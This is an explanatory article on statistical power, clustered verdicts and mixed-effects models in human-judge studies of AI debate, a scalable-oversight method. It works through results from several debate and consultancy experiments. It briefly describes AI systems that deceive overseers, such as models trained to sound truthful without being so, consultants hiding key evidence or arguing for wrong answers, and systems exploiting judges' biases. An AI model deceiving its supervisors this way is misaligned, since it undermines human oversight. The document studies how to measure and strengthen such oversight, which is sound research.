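# Statistical power and clustered data in AI debate studies with few human judges

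## What a human debate study measures, and how small the studies are

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people who oversee them. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a person who lacks their knowledge follows the argument and picks an answer. A human debate study measures how often people pick the right answer this way, and whether they do better than with some other kind of help. The studies are small. The main ones had between 19 and 507 participants, and most collected many answers from each. The conclusions these numbers can support depend on what the experiments count.

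### Why researchers test debate on people

AI developers train their assistants partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score or rank a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training yields models that sound truthful without being so. In a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael gave the example of an AI-written report on public policy or scientific experimentation, which a reader without the relevant science cannot usefully correct. Researchers call the problem of supervising such outputs scalable oversight.

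Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as one answer to it. A system that makes a false claim faces an opponent with equal knowledge and a reason to expose the falsehood. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, which depends partly on the judge. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) lists human cognitive biases as an important reason to doubt that truthful arguments will reliably have the advantage. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) adds that advanced systems may learn to exploit a judge's prior beliefs.

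Language models can replace the human judges, as they did in the experiments of Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), and this makes large samples cheap. Carro and colleagues analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by language models. But evidence about human supervisors has to come from people, because the two kinds of judge may respond to different arguments. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) saw signs of this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* when they showed people debates by weaker models.

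An experimenter also needs questions with known answers that the judge cannot work out alone. Experimenters usually give the experts a text and withhold it from the judge. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both took questions about old science fiction stories from QuALITY, a public dataset of reading comprehension questions on long texts. General knowledge helps little with these questions because the stories are fiction. In 91 percent of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge began within five points of even odds. By contrast, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, deliberately had judges assess claims about COVID-19, a subject on which the judges already held opinions.

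In a human debate study, a person called the judge answers questions, and the experimenters score each final answer, or verdict, as right or wrong. A protocol is the set of rules for how the judge gets help. Debate is one protocol, and it is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. A judge who always believed the consultant would score 50 percent, the same as a judge who guessed. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, with one knowledgeable but unreliable adviser and nobody to contradict it. The accuracy gap is the difference between the two protocols in the share of correct verdicts, and most claims in favor of debate are based on it.

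### One verdict from start to finish

Michael and colleagues print several debate transcripts that they selected as interesting. One debate is about "The Cool War", a story of rival spies, and the question is why Pashkov, a Russian agent, sold small arms to some Cubans. Answer A is that he wanted a scapegoat for his own plans, and answer B is that he wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans. The two human debaters have read the story. The judge has not, and sees only what the debaters write. Each turn can be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software marks as genuine.

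The judge starts at 50 percent for each answer. Both debaters then submit opening statements at the same time. Debater A quotes a passage in which the authorities have arrested two Cubans, who protest that someone framed them. Debater B quotes Pashkov telling the Cubans that his side welcomes any disturbance near the United States. The judge moves to 70 percent for B and asks both sides for more of the text. After the second round, the judge moves to 60 percent for A. In the third, debater A quotes the sentence in which Pashkov leaves an invoice, taken from the Cubans, in a stolen car. The judge notes that A's evidence comes later in the story than B's and that B has not contested it, then puts 99 percent on A, the correct answer, and ends the debate.

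All of this counts as a single 1 in the accuracy figure. A judge who had stopped at 60 percent for A would also have added a 1, and this judge would have added a 0 if they had stopped after the opening statements. A different judge took the same question in a consultancy, where the expert argued for B, and did not reach the right answer. These two verdicts are not enough to rank the protocols, because another judge or a more skilled debater could have reversed either one. Researchers therefore collect many verdicts and compare the share that is correct under each protocol.

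In all three studies the verdict is the judge's final answer, but the procedure leading up to it varies. Judges in the study by Michael and colleagues chose when to stop, and lost a little of their score for every extra round. Khan and colleagues used AI debaters and fixed the length at three rounds; in some of their protocols the judge questioned the experts, and in others the judge only read a finished transcript. Rahman and colleagues asked judges for a true-or-false answer before the session and again after three rounds, so that they could also see who had changed their mind.

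### What 80 correct verdicts out of 100 can show

Suppose that judges give 100 verdicts under one protocol and 80 are correct, so the observed accuracy is 80 percent. Suppose also that the verdicts are independent, meaning that knowing whether one is correct doesn't help predict whether another is. Most of these studies break that assumption, but it makes the basic ideas easier to see. Researchers want to know the accuracy the protocol would show over an unlimited supply of similar judges and questions. The observed accuracy is an estimate of that figure, and another 100 verdicts might have given 76 or 85 percent.

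The standard error measures the typical size of that chance variation. For a proportion *p* from *n* independent verdicts it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04,$$

or 4 percentage points. Because *n* sits under a square root, precision is expensive: halving the standard error to 2 points takes 400 verdicts.

A 95 percent confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which here gives roughly 72 to 88 percent. The 95 percent means that if researchers repeated the study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true accuracy.

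A p-value is calculated from a null hypothesis, a specific claim that the researchers hope to reject, such as that the judges are guessing and their true accuracy is 50 percent. The p-value is the probability, if that claim is true, of a result at least as far from 50 percent as the one observed. For 80 correct verdicts out of 100, it is about one in a billion. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and a significant effect may be small. With 10,000 independent verdicts, an accuracy of 51 percent would differ significantly from guessing.

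Power is the probability that a study produces a significant result if an effect of a stated size exists. With 100 verdicts, about 60 must be correct for the result to differ significantly from guessing. A study of that size will almost certainly reach this threshold if the protocol's true accuracy is 80 percent. If the true accuracy is 60 percent, the study will miss the real effect about half the time. A power figure therefore means little without its effect size. Recchia and colleagues estimated by simulation that 106 participants would provide 90 percent power to detect an improvement of about four correct answers out of 48.

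Debate studies mostly compare two protocols with each other, which is harder than comparing one protocol with guessing, because both accuracies are uncertain. Let a second protocol produce 70 correct verdicts out of another 100. The accuracy gap is 10 points, and its standard error combines the two sources of error:

$$SE_{gap} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100} + \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} \approx 0.061.$$

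The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in accuracy runs from about −2 to 22 points, and the p-value is about 0.10. A gap that would matter a good deal in practice is not statistically significant at this sample size. If the true accuracies were 80 and 70 percent, a study with 100 independent verdicts per protocol would have a little over a one-in-three chance of finding a significant difference.

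### How large the studies are

Human verdicts are slow to collect. Khan and colleagues paid for more than a thousand hours of judging across their human experiments. Rahman and colleagues screened 650 candidates to find 68 judges with suitable prior beliefs, and each session took about 11 minutes. In the main experiment of Recchia and colleagues, participants spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Michael and colleagues took nearly a year to get from their first pilots to their final results.

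Questions are also scarce. A judge who has followed one debate about a story knows too much to judge a second, so both studies that used QuALITY allowed each judge only one question per story. After applying that restriction and several quality filters, Khan and colleagues had 200 usable questions for all their human experiments and kept 47 for the final test.

| Study | Participants | Questions | Verdicts | What participants judged |
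|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 19 | about 107 in the human debates | 413 | Debates and consultancies about short stories |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 | 47 | 953 | Debates and consultancies about short stories |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 | 121 claims | 896 | Debates and consultancies about COVID-19 claims |
| Recchia and colleagues | 106 | 48 | up to 5,088 | AI answers, with or without AI-written research guidance |
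| Carro and colleagues | 507 | 10 topics, 100 subtopics | 507 | Debates and consultancies about little-known science and technology |

The table's figure of 107 questions for Michael and colleagues is calculated from their reported average of 1.45 human debates per question. Their 19 participants also served as the human debaters. Recchia and colleagues' main experiment tested a related oversight protocol rather than debate, but their row is useful for comparing scale. The figure of 5,088 assumes that all 106 people answered all 48 questions.

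The samples are also smaller within each protocol. The 413 sessions of Michael and colleagues consist of 154 debates and 96 consultancies with human experts, and 87 debates and 76 consultancies with an AI model in the expert's role. Carro and colleagues divided their 507 participants among five conditions, so each had about a hundred people, close to the number in the worked example above. Rahman and colleagues ran 448 debates and 448 consultancies, but their judges averaged 8.8 debates and 6.6 consultancies, which fits those totals only if about 51 of the 68 judges took part in any debates.

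In the study by Khan and colleagues, 21 judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions, covering nearly all of the 987 possible pairings of judge and question. Each judge gave about 45 verdicts and each question received about 20. For an accuracy of 80 percent, the formula above gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points with 953 independent observations, 5.8 if there are only 47, and 8.7 if there are only 21.

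Studies differ in what they count as an observation. Michael and colleagues treated every session as independent in their main analysis, though they acknowledged in a footnote that this was not strictly true. Recchia and colleagues reduced each participant's 48 answers to one score for their main test and compared the scores of 106 people. Carro and colleagues had as many verdicts as participants, but all 507 verdicts concern the same 10 topics. If verdicts from one judge, or on one question, tend to be right or wrong together, the largest number in a study's row of the table overstates the evidence.

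## Why verdicts from the same judge or question are not independent

A judge who reads carelessly will make mistakes on many questions, and many judges will get a question wrong if its answer depends on a faint hint in the story. Verdicts that share a judge, question, story, topic or discussion room therefore tend to resemble one another. A set of such verdicts is called a cluster. The formula √(p(1−p)/n) assumes that all verdicts are independent, but each verdict in a cluster partly repeats the information in the others.

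### How much information clustered verdicts carry

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, measures the resemblance. It is the share of the total variance in verdicts that lies between clusters:

$$ICC = \frac{\sigma^2_{between}}{\sigma^2_{between} + \sigma^2_{within}}.$$

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) equals the correlation between two verdicts from the same cluster. When the clusters are judges, an ICC of 0 means that one verdict from a judge doesn't help predict that judge's next one. An ICC of 1 means that each judge is either always right or always wrong, so a second verdict from the same judge adds no information.

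Suppose 20 judges answer 20 questions each, no two judges share a question, and average accuracy is 80 percent. The total variance of a verdict is then 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the judges' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, so that most lie between 71 and 89 percent, the variance between judges is 0.09² ≈ 0.008, and the ICC is 0.008/0.16 = 0.05.

The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate. The variance of a sum of *m* verdicts from one judge has *m* variance terms, as it would for independent verdicts, plus *m*(*m* − 1) covariance terms, each equal to the ICC times the variance of a verdict. Dividing by what independent verdicts would give leaves

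$$DE = 1 + (m - 1) \times ICC.$$

Here the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. The effective sample size, the number of independent verdicts that would give the same precision, is 400/1.95, or about 205. The standard error of the accuracy rises from 2.0 to 2.8 percentage points.

An ICC as small as 0.05 matters when each judge answers many questions, because the formula multiplies it by the cluster size minus one. If each of the 20 judges answered 100 questions, the study would have 2,000 verdicts but an effective sample size of only 336. The effective sample size cannot exceed 20/0.05 = 400, however many questions the judges answer.

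### Where the resemblance comes from

Khan and colleagues read the transcripts and explanations behind all 161 wrong verdicts in their final test to find the causes of error. A single error could have several causes. In 25 percent of the wrong debate verdicts, the judge had misread the debate or missed key evidence. In 26 percent, quotations could not easily demonstrate the correct answer, and in 14 percent the answer required a large inference beyond the text. In 67 percent, the debater arguing for the correct answer had chosen poor quotations. A judge who is inattentive on one question is likely to be inattentive on others, and a question whose answer is hard to demonstrate is hard for every judge.

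A story may also be easy or hard to quote from, which could affect verdicts on every question about it. Khan and colleagues used each story only once in their human experiments, so grouping their verdicts by question is the same as grouping them by story.

Debaters create clusters when they differ in skill and take part in several debates. Michael and colleagues had this problem because their judges were also the human debaters. In the final test by Khan and colleagues, every debater was a copy of GPT-4-Turbo, so no group of verdicts was similar because of an unusually good debater. But the result covers only that one debater, and accuracy was lower when the same judges assessed debates between weaker models.

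Verdicts can be especially similar when several judges read the same transcript. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model with 20 experienced human debaters in 100 debates, each rated by five people. That makes 500 win-or-loss judgments, but all five raters of a debate see the same blunders. Assuming, for illustration, an ICC of 0.3 within a debate, the design effect would be 2.2, and the 500 judgments would carry about as much information as 227 independent ones. The debates also share debaters, since only 20 people took part across all 100. Khan and colleagues avoided shared transcripts by generating a new one for every verdict, even when two judges had the same question under the same protocol.

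How the clusters overlap depends on the study's design. In a nested design, each smaller unit belongs to only one larger unit. In the study by Carro and colleagues, for example, each participant judged a single topic, so participants are nested in topics. In a crossed design, each judge sees many questions and each question goes to many judges, so every verdict belongs to both a judge's cluster and a question's cluster. A design effect calculated for judges alone therefore omits the clustering by question.

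Judges can be crossed with the protocols, so that each judge works under both debate and consultancy, or nested in them, so that each judge works under only one. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) shows that this choice determines which differences between people affect a comparison.

### What cancels when everyone sees both protocols

A careful judge might be right 90 percent of the time with debate and 80 percent with consultancy, while a careless judge is right 75 and 65 percent of the time. The careful judge is 15 points more accurate under both protocols, so subtracting consultancy accuracy from debate accuracy removes that difference in skill. The average gap would be 10 points whichever judge took part.

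If the careless judge instead scored 75 with debate and 55 with consultancy, that judge's gap would be 20 points. The average gap would then depend on how many careful and careless judges the study happened to recruit. Judd and colleagues call the difference between a participant's two conditions a slope. Variation in these slopes contributes to the standard error, while variation in participants' means does not.

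The same reasoning applies to questions. A question that is hard under both protocols has no effect on the gap, provided that it appears equally often under each. A question on which debate is unusually helpful does affect it. The estimated gap therefore differs from the true one for three reasons: the judges may happen to benefit more or less from debate than other judges would, the questions may happen to suit debate more or less than other questions would, and individual verdicts vary by chance. Averaging over *J* judges divides the variance of their gaps by *J*, and averaging over *Q* questions divides the variance of the questions' gaps by *Q*. If these sources of error are unrelated, their variances add:

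$$Var(gap) \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{judges}}{J} + \frac{\sigma^2_{questions}}{Q} + \frac{p_D(1-p_D)}{n_D} + \frac{p_C(1-p_C)}{n_C}.$$

σ*judges* and σ*questions* are the standard deviations of the true gap across judges and across questions, not of skill or difficulty. The last two terms are the sampling noise from *n* verdicts under debate (*D*) and consultancy (*C*). They are slightly too large because *p*(1−*p*) still includes differences in skill and difficulty that cancel when debate is compared with consultancy. The formula also requires each judge and each question to have about as many debates as consultancies.

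When each judge sees only one protocol, differences in skill between judges no longer cancel out of the comparison between protocols. If 21 judges whose accuracies have a standard deviation of 9 points were split into groups of 10 and 11, the difference in average skill between the groups would by itself have a standard error of 3.9 points. The study by Rahman and colleagues seems to fall between this design and one in which every judge sees both protocols, because the skill of the 17 or so judges who apparently did no debates affects only the figure for consultancy.

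### The human experiment by Khan and colleagues

Khan and colleagues ran the largest of the crossed studies. They recruited 30 fluent English speakers through Pareto, a company that supplies annotators by referral, and paid them $35 an hour. The recruits spent one week on 24 easy training questions, seeing the correct answer after each, and a second week on 24 harder questions without feedback. The researchers then dropped everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other judges and everyone whose written explanations were poor, which left 21. They chose not to select on accuracy, because a real supervisor of advanced AI would have no answer key, but later found that ranking the recruits by accuracy gave much the same order.

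Over the next five weeks, the researchers ran seven smaller experiments, with 2,362 verdicts in all, in which they changed the debating model, the prompts, the length of the arguments and the method for selecting persuasive ones. The final test used 47 new questions and took four weeks. It compared interactive and static versions of debate and consultancy. In the interactive versions, the judge could question the experts, while in the static versions the judge only read a transcript. In static consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo had already questioned the expert. A rotating schedule called a Latin square varied which questions each judge saw under which protocol.

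Judges were right in 88 percent of debates and 78 percent of consultancies. In a separate set of verdicts, judges saw only the question and the two answers, and they were right 60 percent of the time. Interaction made no difference to accuracy in debate. The gap between debate and consultancy was statistically significant in both the static version (p = 0.001) and the interactive version (p = 0.048).

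The researchers do not name the test they used to calculate these p-values or explain how they computed the 95 percent confidence intervals for human accuracy, although they specify bootstrapping for their ratings of debater skill and standard errors of the mean for language-model judges. The guide to their public code, ucl-dark's *LLM Debate*, does not name the test either.

The p-values of 0.001 and 0.048 are about what a test that ignored clustering would produce, though some other tests would give similar values. The 953 verdicts come to about 240 per protocol. With samples of that size, a two-sided test that treats every verdict as independent gives p = 0.001 for a gap of about 11 points and p = 0.048 for a gap of about 6.5. The two gaps average roughly 9 points, close to the reported 10.

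An appendix to the study plots the accuracy of each judge and each question. Accuracy varied less between judges in debate than in consultancy. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the consultancies in which the expert argued for the wrong answer, where some judges did far worse than others. When the consultant argued for the right answer, the spread was similar to that in debate. The same pattern was weaker across questions. If some judges are much easier to mislead than others, debate will help those judges more, and this variation does not cancel when debate is compared with consultancy.

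The plots cannot show how large that variation is, because they mix it with chance, and the researchers give no standard deviations. Each judge had about 23 debates and 23 consultancies, so even if all 21 judges had the same true gap, chance alone would give their observed gaps a standard deviation of about 11 points. For questions, with about 10 verdicts in each format, it would be about 17 points.

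In an appendix, Khan and colleagues report that pooling the verdicts of up to six judges on each question, with more weight given to confident ones, raised accuracy in debate from 88 percent to between 95 and 98 percent. Pooling would not have helped if every judge had erred on the same questions, while a simple majority of five would have been right about 98.6 percent of the time if errors had been fully independent. Verdicts on the same question were therefore probably only modestly correlated in debate. However, each judge had read a different transcript, so researchers whose judges share transcripts could not expect the same benefit from pooling.

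### What clustering does to the standard error

The standard deviations of the gap are unknown, so the following calculation assumes 10 points across judges and 20 across questions. A mixed-effects model could estimate both from the raw verdicts. The value for questions is higher because how easily a consultant can hide key evidence probably depends a good deal on the story. Judges' failure to get such evidence out of a consultant arguing for the wrong answer was the most common cause of error in consultancy, contributing to 74 percent of wrong verdicts.

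With 240 verdicts per protocol and accuracies of 88 and 78 percent, sampling noise alone gives a standard error of 3.4 points. Adding the variation across 21 judges and 47 questions gives

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{10^2}{21} + \frac{20^2}{47} + 3.4^2} = \sqrt{4.8 + 8.5 + 11.6} \approx 5.0.$$

For a gap of 10 points, the 95 percent confidence interval widens from about 3 to 17 points to about 0 to 20. Collecting more verdicts from the same people on the same questions shrinks only the last term:

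| Verdicts per protocol | Standard error with independent verdicts | Standard error with the assumed clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| 480 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| 960 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| 2,400 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 3.6 |

The second row roughly describes Khan and colleagues' study when its static and interactive versions are combined. The judges had already answered nearly all of the questions and could not answer one again without already knowing the story, so greater precision would have required new judges or new questions. Sample-size planning addresses how many of each are needed.

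The result is sensitive to the assumed values. If both standard deviations were half as large, the standard error at 240 verdicts would be 3.9 points, not far above the figure for independent verdicts.

### Are the judges and questions samples?

The formula includes a term for judges and another for questions because it treats both as samples from larger populations. Statisticians call such factors random. A factor is fixed when the research is about its particular values, as it is here for debate and consultancy. If the formula treated the 47 questions as fixed, the study would estimate how much debate helps on only those questions, and the term for questions would disappear.

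Clark (1973), in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, criticised language researchers for making this choice without noticing it. An experimenter might test people's memory for one list of nouns and one list of verbs, then check whether the difference was large relative to the variation among people. A significant result would support a claim about other people who read the same lists, but not the intended claim about nouns and verbs in general. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, found the problem still widespread four decades later, for example in studies that use a few photographs to represent a whole ethnic group.

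The error can produce false positives in a debate study even if the data are collected correctly. If debate has no average advantage across all questions of a certain kind, but its effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, a random set of 47 questions will typically favor one protocol by about 3 points. With enough judges, a test that treats the questions as fixed is almost certain to find this difference significant. The difference would be real for those 47 questions but would tend to disappear with a new set. *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (Forster and Dickinson, 1976) simulated language experiments and found that, in extreme cases, tests across only people or only words produced at least ten times the intended rate of false positives.

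Clark's remedy was to combine the two tests. Each yields an F statistic, which for two conditions is the square of the effect divided by its standard error. If *F*₁ comes from the test across people and *F*₂ from the test across words, the combined statistic min*F*′ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{minF'} = \frac{1}{F_1} + \frac{1}{F_2}.$$

Min*F*′ adds the two squared standard errors, much as the variance formula for the gap adds its terms for judges and questions. This can greatly change a conclusion. In a seminar presentation, Schuurman (2011) described an experiment whose effect was significant across people and marginally significant across words, but had a combined p-value of 0.195. Because both standard errors contain the ordinary sampling noise, min*F*′ includes that noise twice. This helps explain why Forster and Dickinson found it very conservative when the words differed little or the treatment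 had a similar effect on everyone.

Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to Deal with "The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy"*, replied that researchers had misunderstood the problem. In Schuurman's summary of their position, the test across people is biased because the words in one condition may be harder than those in the other, but careful matching or counterbalancing removes most of that difference and makes the simpler test sufficient. Khan and colleagues counterbalanced by rotating the questions through the protocols, but this only equalizes difficulty. If debate helps much more on some questions than on others, the average gap still depends on which 47 questions were chosen, however they are rotated. Raaijmakers and colleagues are right when the effect is about the same for every item, which means that σ*questions* in the formula is close to zero.

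Another objection is that the judges should count as fixed because the performance of other people is irrelevant. Khan and colleagues chose and trained their 21 judges for the task rather than drawing them at random from the public, and an AI company that used debate would do the same with its own staff.

An analysis can leave out the term for judges if the same 21 people will do the supervising, as when a company wants to know whether debate helps its permanent team. But most readers of the study want to know whether debate would help another group recruited and trained in a similar way. The 21 judges are only a sample of the people who would pass the selection filter, and a second round of hiring would have produced a different group. Selection probably makes judges more alike, especially when the criterion is agreement with each other, which is a reason to assume a smaller but nonzero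 σ*judges*.

Accepting the objection also makes only a small difference. With the values assumed above, dropping the term for judges reduces the standard error from 5.0 to 4.5 points. There is no comparable case for dropping the term for questions, because the answers to these 47 questions are already known and the results are useful only if they apply to other questions.

New questions are therefore the more valuable test. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* (Westfall, Judd and Kenny, 2015) recommends that a replication use new materials, and often more of them, just as it would use new participants. The iteration phase of Khan and colleagues comes close to such a test. Six of the seven earlier experiments included both protocols, with 128 questions that do not appear in the final test, and debate had the higher accuracy in all six. If the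 protocols were equally good and the experiments independent, this would happen about once in 64 tries. But the same 21 people judged all the experiments, so a group that happened to be unusually easy for consultants to mislead would have produced the same results.

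## Mixed-effects models of judge accuracy

The standard errors above depend on assumed values for how much the accuracy gap varies between judges and between questions. A mixed-effects model estimates that variation and the gap together from the verdicts. Michael and colleagues used one to check their main result.

### Log odds

A model that simply added percentage points could predict impossible accuracies. If a protocol adds 10 points and a strong judge already scores 95 percent, the sum is 105. Statisticians therefore model the log odds of a correct verdict. The odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, so an accuracy of 80 percent means odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The log odds are the natural logarithm of that number, here 1.39. They are 0 at 50 percent and have no upper or lower limit. To turn log odds η back into a probability, use

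$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\eta}}.$$

A given change in log odds multiplies the odds by the same factor at any starting accuracy, but the resulting change in percentage points depends on where accuracy starts. A change of −0.7 halves the odds, because *e*^−0.7 ≈ 0.5. It lowers accuracy from 95 to 90 percent, from 86 to 75 percent, or from 60 to 43 percent.

### The model term by term

Let *x* be 0 for debate and 1 for consultancy. For judge *j* and question *q*, a full model of a crossed study is

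$$\log\frac{p_{jq}}{1-p_{jq}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + u_j + v_q + (a_j + b_q)\,x.$$

*Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) builds a similar model one term at a time for a word recognition experiment, and the same order works for verdicts. The intercept β₀ is the log odds of a correct verdict in debate. The protocol effect β₁ is the change in log odds from debate to consultancy. A model with only these two terms treats every verdict as independent.

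The random intercept *u*ⱼ raises or lowers judge *j*'s log odds by the same amount under both protocols, and it is positive for a judge who is more accurate than average. The random intercept *v*_q likewise raises the log odds for an easy question and lowers them for a hard one. The model treats the judges as a sample from a larger population by assuming that their values come from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. It estimates the variance of that distribution instead of a separate coefficient for each judge.

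The random slopes *a*ⱼ and *b*_q let the protocol effect differ across judges and questions. A judge whom consultants mislead easily has a negative *a*ⱼ, because that judge's accuracy falls more than others' when the opposing debater is absent. The variances of these slopes correspond to σ²*judges* and σ²*questions* in the earlier formula for the gap. A model with only random intercepts assumes that debate helps every judge equally, so a chance surplus of easily misled judges will appear as an effect of the protocol.

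Software fits the model by searching for the coefficients and variances that make the observed verdicts most probable, averaged over the possible values of the random effects. For right-or-wrong outcomes, it has to approximate that average. *Fitting generalized linear mixed-effects models using lme4*, by Ly, Christensen and colleagues, describes how lme4, a widely used R package, does this. It warns that the package's default approximation can be unreliable when each cluster has few outcomes, and gives the example of a medical dataset with about 6.5 yes-or-no observations per patient. Debate studies can have even fewer outcomes per judge. In the study by Michael and colleagues, 19 people judged 96 human consultancies, or about five each.

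### The study by Michael and colleagues

All 19 participants worked for New York University at the time. Twelve were undergraduates on its debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with long experience of Jewish legal reasoning. The six researchers knew what the study was testing and served as both debaters and judges. Participants received hourly pay, and leaderboards ranked them by score. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. The logarithmic term rewards judges for reporting their real confidence.

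The questions came from the hard subset of QuALITY, where most annotators given 45 seconds with the story answered incorrectly and all those given unlimited time answered correctly. Michael and colleagues kept only questions that needed more than a sentence or two of context. They paired each correct answer with the wrong answer that annotators had most often picked as the best distractor. Because a few questions were ambiguous or had a faulty answer key, the researchers used the debaters' ratings of the keys to estimate that even an excellent judge would score about 92.5 percent.

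The four conditions were debate and consultancy, each with either human experts or GPT-4. With human experts, judges were right in 84 percent of 154 debates and 74 percent of 96 consultancies, a significant difference on a test of two proportions (p = 0.04). The percentages in the study's error analysis imply that judges were wrong in 24 of these debates and 25 of these consultancies, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the accuracy gap of about 0 to 21 percentage points.

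With GPT-4 as the expert, judges were right in 78 percent of 87 debates and 80 percent of 76 consultancies. Michael and colleagues report no difference between the two, but the samples are too small to rule one out. The confidence interval for the difference runs from about −15 to 10 points, so it barely excludes an advantage for debate as large as the one observed with human experts.

Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was a poor liar. Judges were right 60 percent of the time when a human consultant argued for the wrong answer, and 87 percent of the time when GPT-4 did. The researchers take this as evidence that more skilled experts make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. If so, debate should become more valuable as AI systems improve. The evidence for this trend is weaker than the evidence for the accuracy gap between debate and consultancy. That gap is about 12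 points larger with human experts than with GPT-4, but even if all verdicts are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 8 points and the p-value is about 0.14.

The timing of the sessions complicates both comparisons. Data collection ran from February to August 2023, but the researchers developed consultancy only in June and added GPT-4 in July. Some participants left and others joined during the study. Everyone saw the correct answer after each session, so judges could learn from their mistakes. General improvement over the months would favor consultancy, which came later, while participants' much greater practice with debate by the summer would favor debate. The design cannot separate either influence from the effect of the protocol.

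### Adjusting for differences between judges

Because different people judged in different months, the debates may have had better judges than the consultancies. Michael and colleagues tested this in an appendix with a mixed-effects logistic model. Human debate is the reference condition, and the model has a coefficient for each of the other three conditions. It also has a random intercept for each judge and random slopes that let each judge do better or worse than usual in a particular condition.

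The intercept is 1.8, which converts to 86 percent accuracy in debate. The coefficient for human consultancy is −0.7 (p = 0.0487), and 1.8 − 0.7 = 1.1 converts to 75 percent accuracy. The gap of about 11 points is close to the 10 points in the raw data. The p-value implies a standard error of about 0.36 and a confidence interval for the coefficient from −1.4 to just below 0. With the intercept held at 1.8, consultancy accuracy could be between 60 and 86 percent.

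The table converts all four coefficients the same way. Its last column gives the accuracy of judges one standard deviation below and above the typical judge, calculated from the variances that Michael and colleagues report.

| Condition | Observed accuracy | Coefficient | Typical judge | Range across judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 84% | 0 (reference) | 86% | 79–90% |
| Human consultancy | 74% | −0.7 | 75% | 60–86% |
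| AI debate | 78% | −0.5 | 79% | 60–90% |
| AI consultancy | 80% | 0.0 | 86% | 52–97% |

A coefficient converted to a probability gives the accuracy of a judge whose random effects are all zero, which differs from the average accuracy over judges. In AI consultancy, where the estimated differences between judges are very large, such a judge scores 86 percent, but the observed average is 80 percent. Weak judges lower the average more than strong judges raise it, because strong judges are already near 100 percent.

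The judge variance of 0.2 can be turned into an intraclass correlation. On the log-odds scale, the variance within a judge is fixed at π²/3 ≈ 3.29, the variance of the logistic distribution, so

$$ICC = \frac{0.2}{0.2 + 3.29} \approx 0.06.$$

That figure applies to human debate. Human consultancy has an additional slope variance of 0.3, which raises its ICC to 0.5/3.79, or about 0.13. Judges therefore seem to differ more when they have only a consultant to rely on, as Khan and colleagues also found. But the model's structure partly guarantees this result. Each other condition adds its own variance to the 0.2 that all four share, so the estimated variance between judges can never be lower in consultancy than in debate. Bolker (2024) notes in *choosing random effects terms in mixed models* that the results of such simplified models depend on the choice of reference condition.

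The two best judges were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged between them, but one or two perfect records among 19 judges are weak evidence of exceptional ability or of larger differences in skill. A judge with a true accuracy of 84 percent would get 18 debates in a row right almost 5 percent of the time.

Adding the judge effects hardly changed the p-value, for two reasons. Differences in overall skill largely cancel for judges who worked under both protocols. The slopes increase the standard error from about 0.32, when verdicts are treated as independent, to 0.36, but the estimated effect also grew slightly in size, from −0.65 to −0.7. The model is good evidence that the gap did not arise merely because better judges took the debates, but it provides much less evidence about other kinds of clustering.

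### Questions, stories and debaters

The model has no terms for questions, stories or debaters. Michael and colleagues checked the first two separately by comparing variances. If a question largely determined whether judges got it right, judges would nearly always reach the same verdict on it, and the variance within questions would be much smaller than overall. In human debate, the variance was 0.15 within questions and 0.13 overall. The researchers concluded that they had no clear evidence that questions had a strong effect.

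This check has little power to detect clustering by question because there were only 1.45 human debates per question on average. Most questions had a single debate and so contributed nothing to the estimate of within-question variance. If every repeated question had exactly two debates, there would be about 48 pairs of verdicts. The variance of a pair is 0 if the verdicts agree and 0.5 if they differ, so an average of 0.15 means that about 14 of the 48 pairs disagreed. Independent verdicts would produce about 13 disagreements, and an ICC of 0.3 would produce about 9. Chance could easily account for a difference of that size, so the data are compatible with anything from no clustering to quite strong clustering by question.

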